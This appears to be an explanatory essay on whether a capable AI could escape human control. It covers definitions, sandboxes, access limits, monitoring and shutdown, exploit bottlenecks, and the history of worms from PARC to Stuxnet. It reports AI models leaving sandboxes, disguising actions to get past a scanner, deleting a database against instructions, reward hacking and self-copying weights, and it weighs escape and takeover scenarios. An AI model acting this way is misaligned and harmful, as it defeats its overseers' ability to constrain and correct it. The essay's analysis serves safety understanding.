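# Whether a highly capable AI could slip out of human control, and what computer security suggests about it

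## What loss of control means and how AI systems are kept in check

In writing about artificial intelligence, loss of control means that human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous AI system. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised this concern in the early decades of computing. It has become more practical as companies have turned AI models into agents, which use software tools to take actions over many steps with little human direction. An agent can write and run programs, search files, send messages and operate other software. People control agents with control mechanisms, a broad term for anything that limits what an AI system can do or lets people notice and stop it.

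Experts disagree about how likely these mechanisms are to fail badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review by more than 100 specialists, describes some researchers who think human extinction is a plausible outcome and others who expect that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Part of the dispute is whether an AI would have to invent a new way past its controls, or whether the weaknesses that have let ordinary intruders and self-spreading programs through for decades would be enough. Both possibilities are hard to argue about because "loss of control" can currently refer to a deleted database or to the end of civilisation.

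### Narrow and broad definitions

The wording about inadequate oversight comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as an autonomous, general-purpose AI escaping adequate constraint, "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The word "potentially" makes this definition fairly broad. An incident can qualify before any catastrophe has happened, and whether or not people later regain control of the system, which suits a study of emergency response.

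Bengio and colleagues define loss of control much more narrowly, as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. This wording includes cases where recovery is very difficult but possible. The 2025 edition left that unclear by using the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer definition to reserve the most urgent kind of response for catastrophic cases, and bases its own categories on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible".

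A third approach gives up on a single line. At Apollo Research, an organisation that studies how AI systems might evade oversight, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four published definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. From these the researchers derived three degrees:

- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain, and below roughly $1.4 billion in losses (a threshold adapted from an American national risk assessment).
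- Bounded loss of control: great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction.

The degrees are meant to reflect both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). But Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, so their chart does not separate short disasters from mild harms that are hard to stop. They present the boundaries as approximate, and their vocabulary seems more useful than their numbers.

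Definitions of loss of control differ widely, as one real case shows. A coding agent wiped a company's live production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Stix and colleagues note that this arguably counts as loss of control under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It does not count under the International AI Safety Report's definition, because regaining control was simple. In Apollo's terms it looks like a Deviation. An American bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has the broadest definition. Its list of loss-of-control scenarios includes a system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, taken literally, covers many everyday software problems. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short companion to the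 full study, warns that failing to distinguish between degrees of loss of control invites overreaction to small failures and too little preparation for large ones.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) sets out five warning levels above normal operation, which grade how close loss of control is rather than how severe its consequences are. At the lowest level, worrying behaviour appears only in research settings. At the highest, control mechanisms have failed fundamentally, corrective measures do not work and harm occurs at scale.

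RAND's definition of loss of control is the most useful for asking whether control mechanisms would hold, and Apollo's degrees indicate how bad a given failure is. Under RAND's definition, an agent that gets past one barrier for an afternoon has defeated one control mechanism, but loss of control begins when oversight as a whole can no longer constrain it.

Loss of control can be passive, when people hand so many decisions to AI systems that they can no longer take them back, or active, when a system undermines the measures meant to restrain it. Computer security has most to offer on the active kind. According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires that a system has the necessary capabilities, that it has a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and that people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Control mechanisms mainly limit the opportunity.

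### Four families of control mechanism

Suppose a company gives a coding agent the routine job of fixing a bug that sometimes makes its billing program charge customers twice. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs tests and proposes a correction.

The agent's commands are isolated in a sandbox, a computing environment walled off by software so that what runs inside cannot affect what lies outside. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions. The sandbox might hold a copy of the billing code and a list of invented customers, with no route to the internet or the live database. If the agent deletes everything it can reach, the company loses only the copy and the invented data. The strictest form of isolation is an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from any outside network. The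 model itself can run outside the sandbox. Its weights, the large file of learned numbers it needs to run, are commonly stored on the developer's own servers.

Access limits cover what the agent may do with what it can reach. Stix and colleagues separate affordances, the resources and opportunities available to a system, from permissions, its authorisation to use them in particular ways. For example, a connection to the customer database is an affordance, and the right to read records but not delete them is a permission. The billing agent may need last month's charges, but it doesn't need the payroll or the right to put its correction into service before an engineer has approved it. Access limits are meant to cap the damage a mistake can do. Security practice has long had a rule for this, called least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task needs.

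Monitoring shows what an agent is doing, which isolation and access limits do not. It can involve activity logs, an engineer who reviews them, or a second AI model that reads the agent's actions and written reasoning. It is meant to reveal trouble that the barriers did not prevent, early enough for someone to act. Many checks look at one action at a time. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that this proved inadequate for a model that worked alone for long periods, because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI then built a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it. Even so, Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do.

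Shutdown is the last resort, meant to limit the damage once other measures have failed. Shutting down the billing agent means ending its session, cancelling its passwords and discarding the sandbox. A developer can also withdraw a model from use altogether and lock away its weights. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a draft American bill from July 2026 would require large developers to be technically able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. Shutdown works only if somebody knows that something needs to be stopped and can reach every running copy.

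### Some terms from computer security

People write and configure all of these mechanisms, and they make mistakes. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its setup that lets someone do what the designers meant to prevent. Some vulnerabilities remain open years after becoming public because the owners of the affected machines never installed the fix. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix is available when an attacker first uses it.

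A credential is a password, key or token that proves the right to use a system. Someone who holds a valid one may not need a vulnerability in the software, because the computer cannot distinguish a thief who has the right password from the password's owner. If an engineer has left the database password in a file among the billing code, the coding agent can read it and use it to get past a limit on its access without exploiting any flaw.

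A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without human help. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers controlled remotely. The two often go together because a worm can assemble a botnet, but "worm" refers to how a program spreads, not to who controls the infected computers. Neither term implies that the program is intelligent.

### Leaving, lasting and doing harm

People who discuss an AI "escaping" often conflate three stages: leaving the permitted environment, continuing to run unnoticed or unstopped, and doing serious harm. An AI that succeeds at one stage may still fail at the next.

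AI models have already left their sandboxes. Fortune (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, one of the models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, had also left its sandboxes in other tests, without entering any other company's systems. During a safety test, Anthropic's Mythos model gained internet access it was not supposed to have and used it to email a researcher about a task. When a model running on the developer's servers leaves its sandbox, its commands reach further than intended, but its weights have not moved, and the developer can still end the run if somebody notices.

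To stay out of human control, an AI would have to keep using its developer's computers in secret or get its weights onto machines that nobody is watching. A common term for either result is a rogue deployment, a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Bengio and colleagues treat this persistence as a separate capability. In February 2026 they judged that models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, although in one laboratory study a model copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers. Some of that evidence is out of date, because the replication tests they chart used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than the agents of late 2026. The distinction between escaping and persisting does not depend on those test results, but estimating how hard it is to persist now would require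 newer ones.

Serious harm requires neither of the other stages. The agent that wiped the production database was working where its owners had put it. Conversely, an AI could run unnoticed on a forgotten server for months and accomplish nothing. The harm depends largely on what Bengio and colleagues call criticality, the importance of the systems that the AI can touch. An error in the software of an electricity grid can do far more damage than the same error in a test copy of a billing program.

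Harm can also continue after an AI has lost the ability to act. Stix and colleagues divide persistence into how hard it is to prevent further actions by the AI and how hard it is to interrupt what it has already started. In a harmless example from OpenAI, a model was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It left its sandbox and posted its results on a public website, against instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. If the model had released a worm instead, shutting down the model would not have kept the worm from spreading.

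### Misuse, faulty set-ups and crossed limits

An AI can end up outside its controls because a human misuses it, because a faulty set-up lets it out, or because it knowingly crosses a limit. The remedy depends on which of these happened.

Loss of control through misuse is the easiest kind to understand. In his early essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio observed that once a recipe for a dangerous autonomous system is widely available, one or a few people with murderous intentions would be enough. Bengio and colleagues add other possible motives, including the belief that less human control over AI would be a good thing and emotional attachment to AI systems, which may lead some people to want the restrictions removed on ethical grounds. A sandbox is little help in such cases, because the person who should maintain it is the one who opens it. Protection has to come earlier, through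 control over who can obtain and run the model.

Containment can fail because of a set-up mistake, without bad intentions from anyone. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes test environments that should have had no internet connection but did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access and asked to break into a fictional target, but they broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own or had deliberately tried to escape. However, the company was judging its own products, and even its own account suggests that the set-up was not the only problem, since one older model recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on. Better configuration would have prevented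 the incidents, but it would not have changed that model's behaviour.

An AI can be said to cross a limit "knowingly" if its written reasoning or comments identify the restriction before it acts to get round it. This use of the word leaves open whether the AI has a mind. In one case OpenAI describes, a scanner blocked a model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then disguised what it was doing, and stated in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that the purpose was to get past the scanner.

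A system with no wish to be free could still do this, apparently because of how developers train it. Training rewards a model for completing tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour led to the reward. If the score does not reflect how the model completed a task, a shortcut scores as well as honest work, and training reinforces the shortcut too. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a well-known early example, a program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly, because that scored points and finishing the race did not matter. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* connects reward hacking to security, suggesting that a model rewarded for finishing tasks may learn to treat a safeguard like any other obstacle.

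Intermediate goals can lead to the same result. Bengio's essay describes how a system pursuing a goal set by humans will form subgoals, some of which nobody intended. The billing agent might need a software library that its sandbox blocks it from downloading. A less capable agent would report the problem and stop, but a more persistent one would look for another route, find the password that the engineer left in the code, and use it. The agent would only have to give the repair more weight than the restriction, even if it had no preference about its own freedom.

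Something close to this happened in the training contest. OpenAI had told its model to post results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules called for public submissions. The model followed the contest's rules and spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox so that it could submit publicly. Earlier models in the same position had given up. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so they may have crossed some limits more because they forgot an instruction than because they weighed one aim against another. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that models also cross limits when a task appears impossible and offers no safe way to stop. It has begun rewarding models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or halting.

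A harmless motive gives only limited reassurance. A system can resist shutdown for the same reason it evades a scanner, which is to finish its task. The motive does affect what the people in charge are likely to see, because a model that is only trying to finish its work may have little reason to hide how it does so. The model that evaded OpenAI's scanner told its user what it was doing.

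## Would an AI need a new method to escape?

The OpenAI model that left its sandbox during the training contest first spent an hour finding a vulnerability. OpenAI may not have known about the flaw, but searching a barrier for mistakes is one of the oldest approaches in computer security. Whether the model used a new method therefore depends on whether "new" refers to the specific flaw or the general approach. People who argue about whether an AI would need a new method to escape often use the word in different ways, and some of them disagree less than it seems.

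### Three meanings of "new"

An attack can be new in three ways. It can work through a mechanism defenders have never considered. It can exploit a new flaw of a familiar kind, such as a well-understood programming mistake in a place where nobody had noticed it. Or it can combine familiar steps, none of which would be enough alone, in a new way. For example, a burglar might borrow a neighbour's ladder to reach a window that everyone knew was open.

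Zero-days are new flaws by definition, but few are of a new kind. *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022), written for Project Zero, a Google team that studies such flaws, examines the 58 zero-days that defenders caught attackers using that year. Only two struck the team as novel. One stood out for its technical sophistication, and the other escaped a sandbox through errors in a program's logic instead of the usual memory corruption. Attackers have relied on memory corruption for decades, and it accounted for 39 of the 58 zero-days.

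Many zero-days closely resemble flaws that were already public. Stone's *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) put the share at a quarter for 2020, and Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* put it at 17 out of 41 for 2022. In at least one case, the manufacturer had only partly fixed the original flaw, and attackers found a way around the fix.

New combinations of flaws have become more important where defences have improved. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 zero-days that attackers used during 2025. Several attacks on phones needed three or more flaws to reach a single objective, partly because manufacturers had closed the simpler routes.

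These figures cover only attacks that somebody noticed. An unfamiliar kind of attack would be harder to notice, so the figures probably understate how often one occurs. They are better evidence that well-funded attackers keep succeeding without inventing new kinds of attack. An AI may not need a new kind of attack either, though finding flaws in good defences may still take rare and original work.

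### The argument from ordinary weaknesses

The case that an AI would need nothing new in kind has four premises:

1. People of ordinary skill have repeatedly defeated computer controls.
2. The weaknesses they used persist.
3. A highly capable AI would have at least their skills.
4. Developers build the controls around AI systems from the same components as other software.

If all four are true, a highly capable AI could probably get past at least some of its controls by familiar means.

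Ordinary skill used to be enough to launch a major computer worm. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) examined 17 major worm attacks since the late 1990s. Lower-skilled individuals launched many of the early ones, and one of the most widespread worms took an estimated two person-weeks to write. Launching a worm has become harder since about 2005. Email filters improved, and the share of up-to-date Windows XP machines rose from 5% to 90% after Microsoft changed the default update settings. In one sample of malicious programs, the average effort behind each rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. Halstead and Righetti conclude that lower-skilled attackers can no longer launch worms on the old scale. Ordinary skill can still be enough for a smaller intrusion, such as one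 that uses a stolen password.

The weaknesses have persisted too, although not evenly. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of the breaches in Verizon's annual study, according to the company's announcement, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). Software flaws overtook stolen credentials for the first time in the study's 19-year history, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Charrier and colleagues found basic errors, such as failing to check input or permissions properly, even in security and networking products, and these products accounted for 21 of the 90 zero-days in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than a tenth after years of work to harden them, though attackers may also have become better at hiding. Weaknesses persist in computing as a whole, but this does not prove that any one carefully maintained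 barrier has a flaw an intruder can use.

The premise about skill was speculative a few years ago and is now the firmest of the four. An AI system topped a leading American bug-hunting table in June 2025. In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of zero-days, in every major operating system and browser, including one that had survived for 27 years. Until 2026, models were much worse at writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of flaws, than at finding the flaws. Halstead and Righetti describe how an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser and succeeded only twice, both times in a test version without some of the normal protections. Mythos produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws. Criminals are acquiring the skill too. In 2026 Google reported seeing, for the first time, an attacker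 with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to create.

Developers build the controls around AI from ordinary software and hardware. A sandbox depends on an operating system and a chip, and a flaw in either can defeat it. All the 2025 browser sandbox escapes that Charrier and colleagues analysed went through components of the operating system or hardware, not through a general flaw in the browser's own sandbox. How developers arrange these parts can make escape much easier or much harder. An AI developer has some advantages over a browser maker, because a browser has to open almost any page on almost any machine, whereas the AI developer can choose what the sandbox contains, what it connects to and how closely to watch it. But a coding agent can run programs inside its sandbox from the start, while an outside intruder must first find a way to run them on the target machine.

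Even if all four premises hold, they show only that some controls would probably fail, not that the AI would stay free. The record of human intruders is a poor guide to whether it would. A human ejected from a company's network still has a computer and can try again, but an AI whose weights remain on its developer's servers can do nothing once the developer stops running it. Escape would not necessarily lead to serious harm, either. Only four of the 17 major worms that Halstead and Righetti examined were the kind that destroys or corrupts data, although several of the others infected more than a million machines and did damage in other ways, such as clogging networks.

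### Large numbers of ordinary ability

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in the blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI systems might make up in numbers for what they lacked in brilliance. He thinks the danger does not depend on a superintelligence with abilities far beyond those of any person, which is what earlier writers had mostly imagined. He sets aside why AI systems would turn on humanity and asks whether they could win if they did.

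Karnofsky considers an AI that can do more or less anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training such a system takes about 10³⁰ operations and that one running copy uses about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. It could instead run some 300 million copies for a year each, a workforce equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, or find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. Karnofsky thinks a population of this size working against humanity would be a civilisation-level problem even if none of its members was cleverer than a capable person.

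Making many attempts raises an AI's chance of escaping, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. Suppose an AI faces three independent barriers, each of which stops nine attempts in ten. A single attempt gets through all three one time in a thousand. If the attempts were also independent of each other, the chance that at least one in a thousand succeeds would be about 63%. Real attempts would not be independent, because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, and a failed attempt may alert somebody who then repairs the barrier. The Firefox results also suggest that repeated attempts are an inefficient substitute for skill, since the weaker model succeeded only twice in hundreds of attempts.

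Karnofsky's larger conclusion also depends on the AI copies avoiding shutdown and cooperating with one another. They would start out on computers that people own and can switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for them, but thinks a large population could probably find some way to protect itself from shutdown. The calculation doesn't support that step. If the AIs did cooperate, Karnofsky expects that there would be no protective balance of power, even if many companies and governments had their own AI systems.

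### Methods that nobody can foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare a superintelligence, an opponent far more capable than any person, to the chess program Stockfish in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). An ordinary player cannot predict Stockfish's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as Stockfish does, but can easily predict that Stockfish will win. The comparison implies that people could not foresee how a superintelligence would escape, but could be fairly sure that it would.

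Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work about AI, presents a stronger version of the idea. Someone in the 11th century might have thought of cooling a house with river water, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because it relies on facts that nobody knew at the time. An advanced AI might likewise have options that rely on facts people don't yet know, and these would be fully new in kind. The entry also gives a case where superior intelligence does not help. Tic-tac-toe is small enough for people to play perfectly, so even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. This holds only as long as the player can do nothing except play the game.

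The chess comparison is more persuasive as a reason to think an AI's moves would be unpredictable than as a reason to think it would win. People can predict that Stockfish will win because they have seen it win many games, under fixed rules and from roughly equal starting positions. A strong player who began with an extra queen would have a real chance against it. Containment is more like that unequal game, since people choose the starting position, though nobody knows how large an advantage would be enough against a superintelligence. In a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), Jakub Kraus similarly objects that intelligence is not the same as power. A very clever system could struggle to steal its own weights if companies guarded them better, or to plot in secret if other models constantly reviewed its outputs. It might also have to contend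 with billions of other AI agents, and Kraus thinks people may be able to align these well enough to prevent widespread collusion.

In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity is "not very good at cybersecurity", and their case does not rest on exotic methods. They expect a smarter-than-human AI to hide its plans until it could get out, possibly before its operators noticed anything wrong. Ordinary security weaknesses might well be enough for that, and unforeseeable methods would matter once people had fixed those weaknesses. Fixing them makes people safer if escape depends on them, but no list of fixes can cover methods that nobody can imagine. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of such systems altogether.

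The view would gain support if AI systems repeatedly got past barriers that specialists had been confident in, by routes the specialists understood only afterwards or not at all. The support would be stronger if people could predict these successes from a system's general ability, as they can in chess. A barrier that held while the systems inside it became much more capable would count against the view. A long series of escapes that all involved familiar kinds of flaw would also count against it, although this would show only that the systems had not needed anything stranger.

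Yudkowsky and Soares would not be much reassured by a barrier that held against weaker systems. Kraus reports their argument that an AI people can safely test operates under different conditions from one that could kill everyone. He replies that they do not explain clearly why they expect such a sharp break between the two, and that without one, each generation of AI could help make the next safer. His reply seems fair. Gradual progress would make earlier tests informative, though not conclusive. If there is a sharp break, tests on weaker systems can neither confirm nor refute the prediction that escape is certain, which would then rest almost entirely on analogy.

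### Rare exploits as a bottleneck

Halstead and Righetti's GovAI report makes the best-developed case that novelty is a real barrier. They asked what keeps more people from releasing worms that destroy data on a large scale, and concluded that the main obstacle is the need for a rare and powerful type of exploit, which they call an "elite exploit." Such an exploit needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run programs on the machine remotely, gives at least administrator-level control, and works on more than ten million systems. Developing one generally requires finding a new flaw, but not a new kind of attack.

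In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits it had stolen from the American National Security Agency. Within about two months, North Korea and Russia had used them in the only two major worms in the data since 2009. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that Russia could probably have developed such exploits itself and may have been saving its own for espionage, but saving them would itself suggest that they are scarce. Brokers also pay an estimated $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, which they would hardly do if thousands of individual hackers could supply one. Turning the exploits into a major worm was not trivial either. Hackers without state backing had access to the same leaked exploits and apparently released nothing as damaging before most owners had patched their machines.

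To estimate the risk, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people and sent them a 16-page version of the research that left out their own estimates. The first wave, in July and August 2025, drew 21 respondents (13 superforecasters and 8 experts). The second, in December 2025 and January 2026, drew 17, of whom only 4 were experts. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report, so the sample may lean towards the report's conclusions.

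Respondents agreed that elite exploits are harder than the other work, but not on how much harder. For a team of ten experienced hackers with a year to spend, the median superforecaster gave a 25% chance of developing an elite exploit and a 50% chance of doing everything else a destructive worm requires. The median expert gave 1% and 5%. The superforecasters' estimates were therefore 10 to 25 times the experts', while the two estimates within each group differed by a factor of two to five. With so few respondents, these answers reasonably support the claim that exploits are the harder part, but only weakly support any particular figure.

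The survey also asked when AI would loosen the bottleneck by enabling a quarter of moderately skilled individual hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. The report's summary gives median answers of 2031 for experts and 2029 for superforecasters, but a later chapter gives 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti now call these forecasts conservative, meaning the change may well come sooner. At the time of the survey, models were good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. Besides its Firefox results, the later model Mythos produced demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix becoming available.

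None of the Mythos exploits that Halstead and Righetti discuss met all four of their criteria. One gave complete remote control of a machine without any action by the victim, but it worked only on an operating system that few servers use. Expert teams with very large computing budgets obtained these results, so it is unclear how much a moderately skilled hacker could have done with the same model. Even so, Halstead and Righetti find it hard to rule out that a version without safeguards would meet their threshold.

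The report is about people who misuse AI, and only part of it applies to an AI acting for itself. The estimates of how many hackers would be willing to release a worm do not apply, because an AI's willingness would depend on its training. The doubt about moderately skilled hackers matters less, since the AI would have its own expertise, though it would still need the computing budget. It could probably do the rest of the work too, because writing exploits and writing worms may both depend on general coding ability, as Halstead and Righetti observe.

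The bottleneck applies mainly to spreading across the world. To leave a single sandbox, an AI needs a flaw in that sandbox or a password that somebody has left within reach, and neither has to work on ten million machines. Even worldwide damage may not require an elite exploit. Expert reviewers suggested that exploiting several weaker flaws in less well-defended software might be enough, which would be a new combination of familiar steps. Halstead and Righetti leave that possibility, and worms that can rewrite themselves after release to get round defences, to later research. An escaped AI that spread this way would be more like those worms than like the fixed programs in the GovAI estimates.

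## What the history of runaway software shows

Self-spreading programs escaped their makers' control decades before anyone built an AI agent. Very skilled programmers wrote some of them, but none of the programs could plan or learn. Their history therefore shows how far software can spread without intelligence of its own, and how well people respond once it has escaped.

### Two experiments that got loose

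In the late 1970s, more than 100 office computers stood idle at night at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California. Shoch and Hupp (1982), in *The "Worm" Programs*, describe using these machines to run programs that were split into pieces across several computers and replaced any piece that stopped. They took the name "worm" from a 1975 novel by John Brunner, in which nobody can kill a "tapeworm" program loose in a network. Their worms did harmless jobs, such as testing network connections and showing a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. The worms moved only onto idle machines whose software accepted them, and Shoch and Hupp left out the code for writing to local disks so that colleagues would not fear for their files.

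One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines. By morning dozens of computers had crashed, and whenever somebody restarted one, the worm soon crashed it again. Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy had become corrupted, so that every new copy failed on arrival while the surviving copies kept looking for replacements. They could not tell which machines were still running the worm, and some were in locked rooms. But they had already prepared an emergency stop because of an "ill-formed but very real concern" about such an event. They sent a message that told every worm on the network to quit. This stopped the worm, but 100 machines around the building had crashed.

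Shoch and Hupp then built a monitor that could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit. They also found that an ordinary network fault could make a worm multiply. If the fault cut the network in two, the parts of the worm on each side would treat the others as lost and replace them, leaving too many when the connection returned. After the test period their worms ran without trouble, one for over a month. Shoch and Hupp had lost control overnight, through a fault they never fully explained, even though conditions strongly favored control. They understood the program, worked in the same building as the machines and had a stop message that every copy still obeyed.

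The Morris worm of November 1988 had no emergency stop. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hide where it came from. *Recurrent Challenges in Autonomous Systems* (Hurst, 2025) describes it as an experiment to measure the size of the internet, which then had about 60,000 computers. Morris had tried to limit how often the worm would copy itself onto a machine that already had it, but he badly underestimated how often it would reach such machines. Copies piled up until machines slowed down or failed. *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (Spafford) cites estimates that the worm affected 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5–10% of the internet.

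When Morris saw what was happening, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and they sent out an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm. The network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. A group at Berkeley published a first remedy less than 12 hours after the worm's discovery, and people at Purdue found a simpler one by that evening. But many sites had disconnected from the internet to protect themselves, which slowed the news of the remedy. The disruption lasted for days. Cleaning up cost between $200 and $53,000 per site, according to court documents cited in eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*

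One question in Morris's appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), was whether prosecutors had to prove that he meant to cause the damage as well as to gain access. The Second Circuit decided that they did not. The kinds of flaw the worm used persisted. Fifteen years after the worm, Spafford noted that programmers had since produced hundreds of new examples of one of them.

### Slammer outran every human response

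The computer worm Slammer, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003. Its author's identity and purpose are unknown. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, analysts found no intent to harm the machines it infected, although a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives.

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reconstructed the worm's growth from internet traffic, including everything that arrived at an otherwise unused network. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take about a second. At that rate, a single copy would become 75,000 in less than two and a half minutes. Code Red, a 2001 worm that doubled about every 37 minutes, would have needed about ten hours. Slammer's growth slowed only when its own traffic clogged the networks. It still infected more than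 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw about six months before the Slammer worm exploited it. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) adds that it knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Washington state.

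Within an hour many sites were blocking the worm's traffic, which was quick by ordinary standards. The blocking relieved the congestion but came far too late to limit the spread. Luckily, the worm's traffic was easy to recognise and of a kind that sites rarely needed for anything important. Moore and colleagues point out that if the worm had used a common service such as the web, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm itself. They conclude that defences against such worms would have to be automatic.

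This is the clearest evidence that software can spread faster than people can respond, because several separate sets of measurements agree on the speed. The spread was practically over before anyone could act, but people could still repair the machines afterwards.

### Conficker and the slow clean-up

Defenders took most of Conficker away from its owners within months but could not get rid of it. A Ukrainian cybercrime group launched the worm in November 2008 to make money. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that Microsoft had just published a patch, but a third of all machines still lacked it in January 2009. The worm infected about ten million machines. According to Halstead and Righetti, it drew so much attention that its owners never dared to use the botnet for a major attack.

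In late January 2009, Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that manage internet names formed the Conficker Working Group. Every day, machines infected with the Conficker worm checked a changing list of internet addresses for new instructions. The group worked out the list in advance and took over or blocked the addresses before the botnet's owners could use them. It made two mistakes in March, and the owners regained part of the botnet. In April they used it to sell fake antivirus software, which nearly a million people bought for $50 to $100 each. Police in several countries arrested people connected with the scheme in 2011.

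The infected machines kept contacting the addresses that defenders now held, so the logs of those contacts showed how fast people cleaned up the machines. Asghari and colleagues analysed these logs for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. A machine's internet address can change from day to day, so they calculated the average number of addresses per hour, which is more reliable for trends than for totals.

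Infections kept growing until about the end of 2010, long after the defenders had cut off most of the botnet. They then fell by 37% a year in the median country. At that rate, the number of infections halves about every 18 months and takes nearly five years to fall by 90%. Six years after the worm appeared, almost a million machines were still infected.

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centres to help internet providers warn customers and clean their machines. Countries with such centres did no better than the others, although there were too few of them in the comparison to rule out a small benefit. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands told Asghari and colleagues that they had passed the Conficker data on to providers, who may have decided that an abandoned botnet was not worth the expense. That decision would have been questionable, because about 15% of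 the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more serious criminal botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. A stricter day-by-day comparison lowered the overlap to 6%, still far more than chance would produce.

Like Conficker, the later botnet Mozi outlived its takedown. A significant part of it was still active nearly two years afterward.

### Weapons that went further than planned

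Stuxnet, which became public in 2010, was a covert military program for sabotaging Iran's uranium enrichment centrifuges. According to Hurst, it spread beyond its target and infected industrial control systems in many countries. Halstead and Righetti note that its destructive part activated only when it detected the control equipment used at the Iranian plant. Most infections elsewhere therefore did not lead to sabotage. Once security companies identified Stuxnet, they could remove it and software makers could close the flaws it used. Because the operation was secret, it is hard to know how much of the wider spread its makers expected and accepted.

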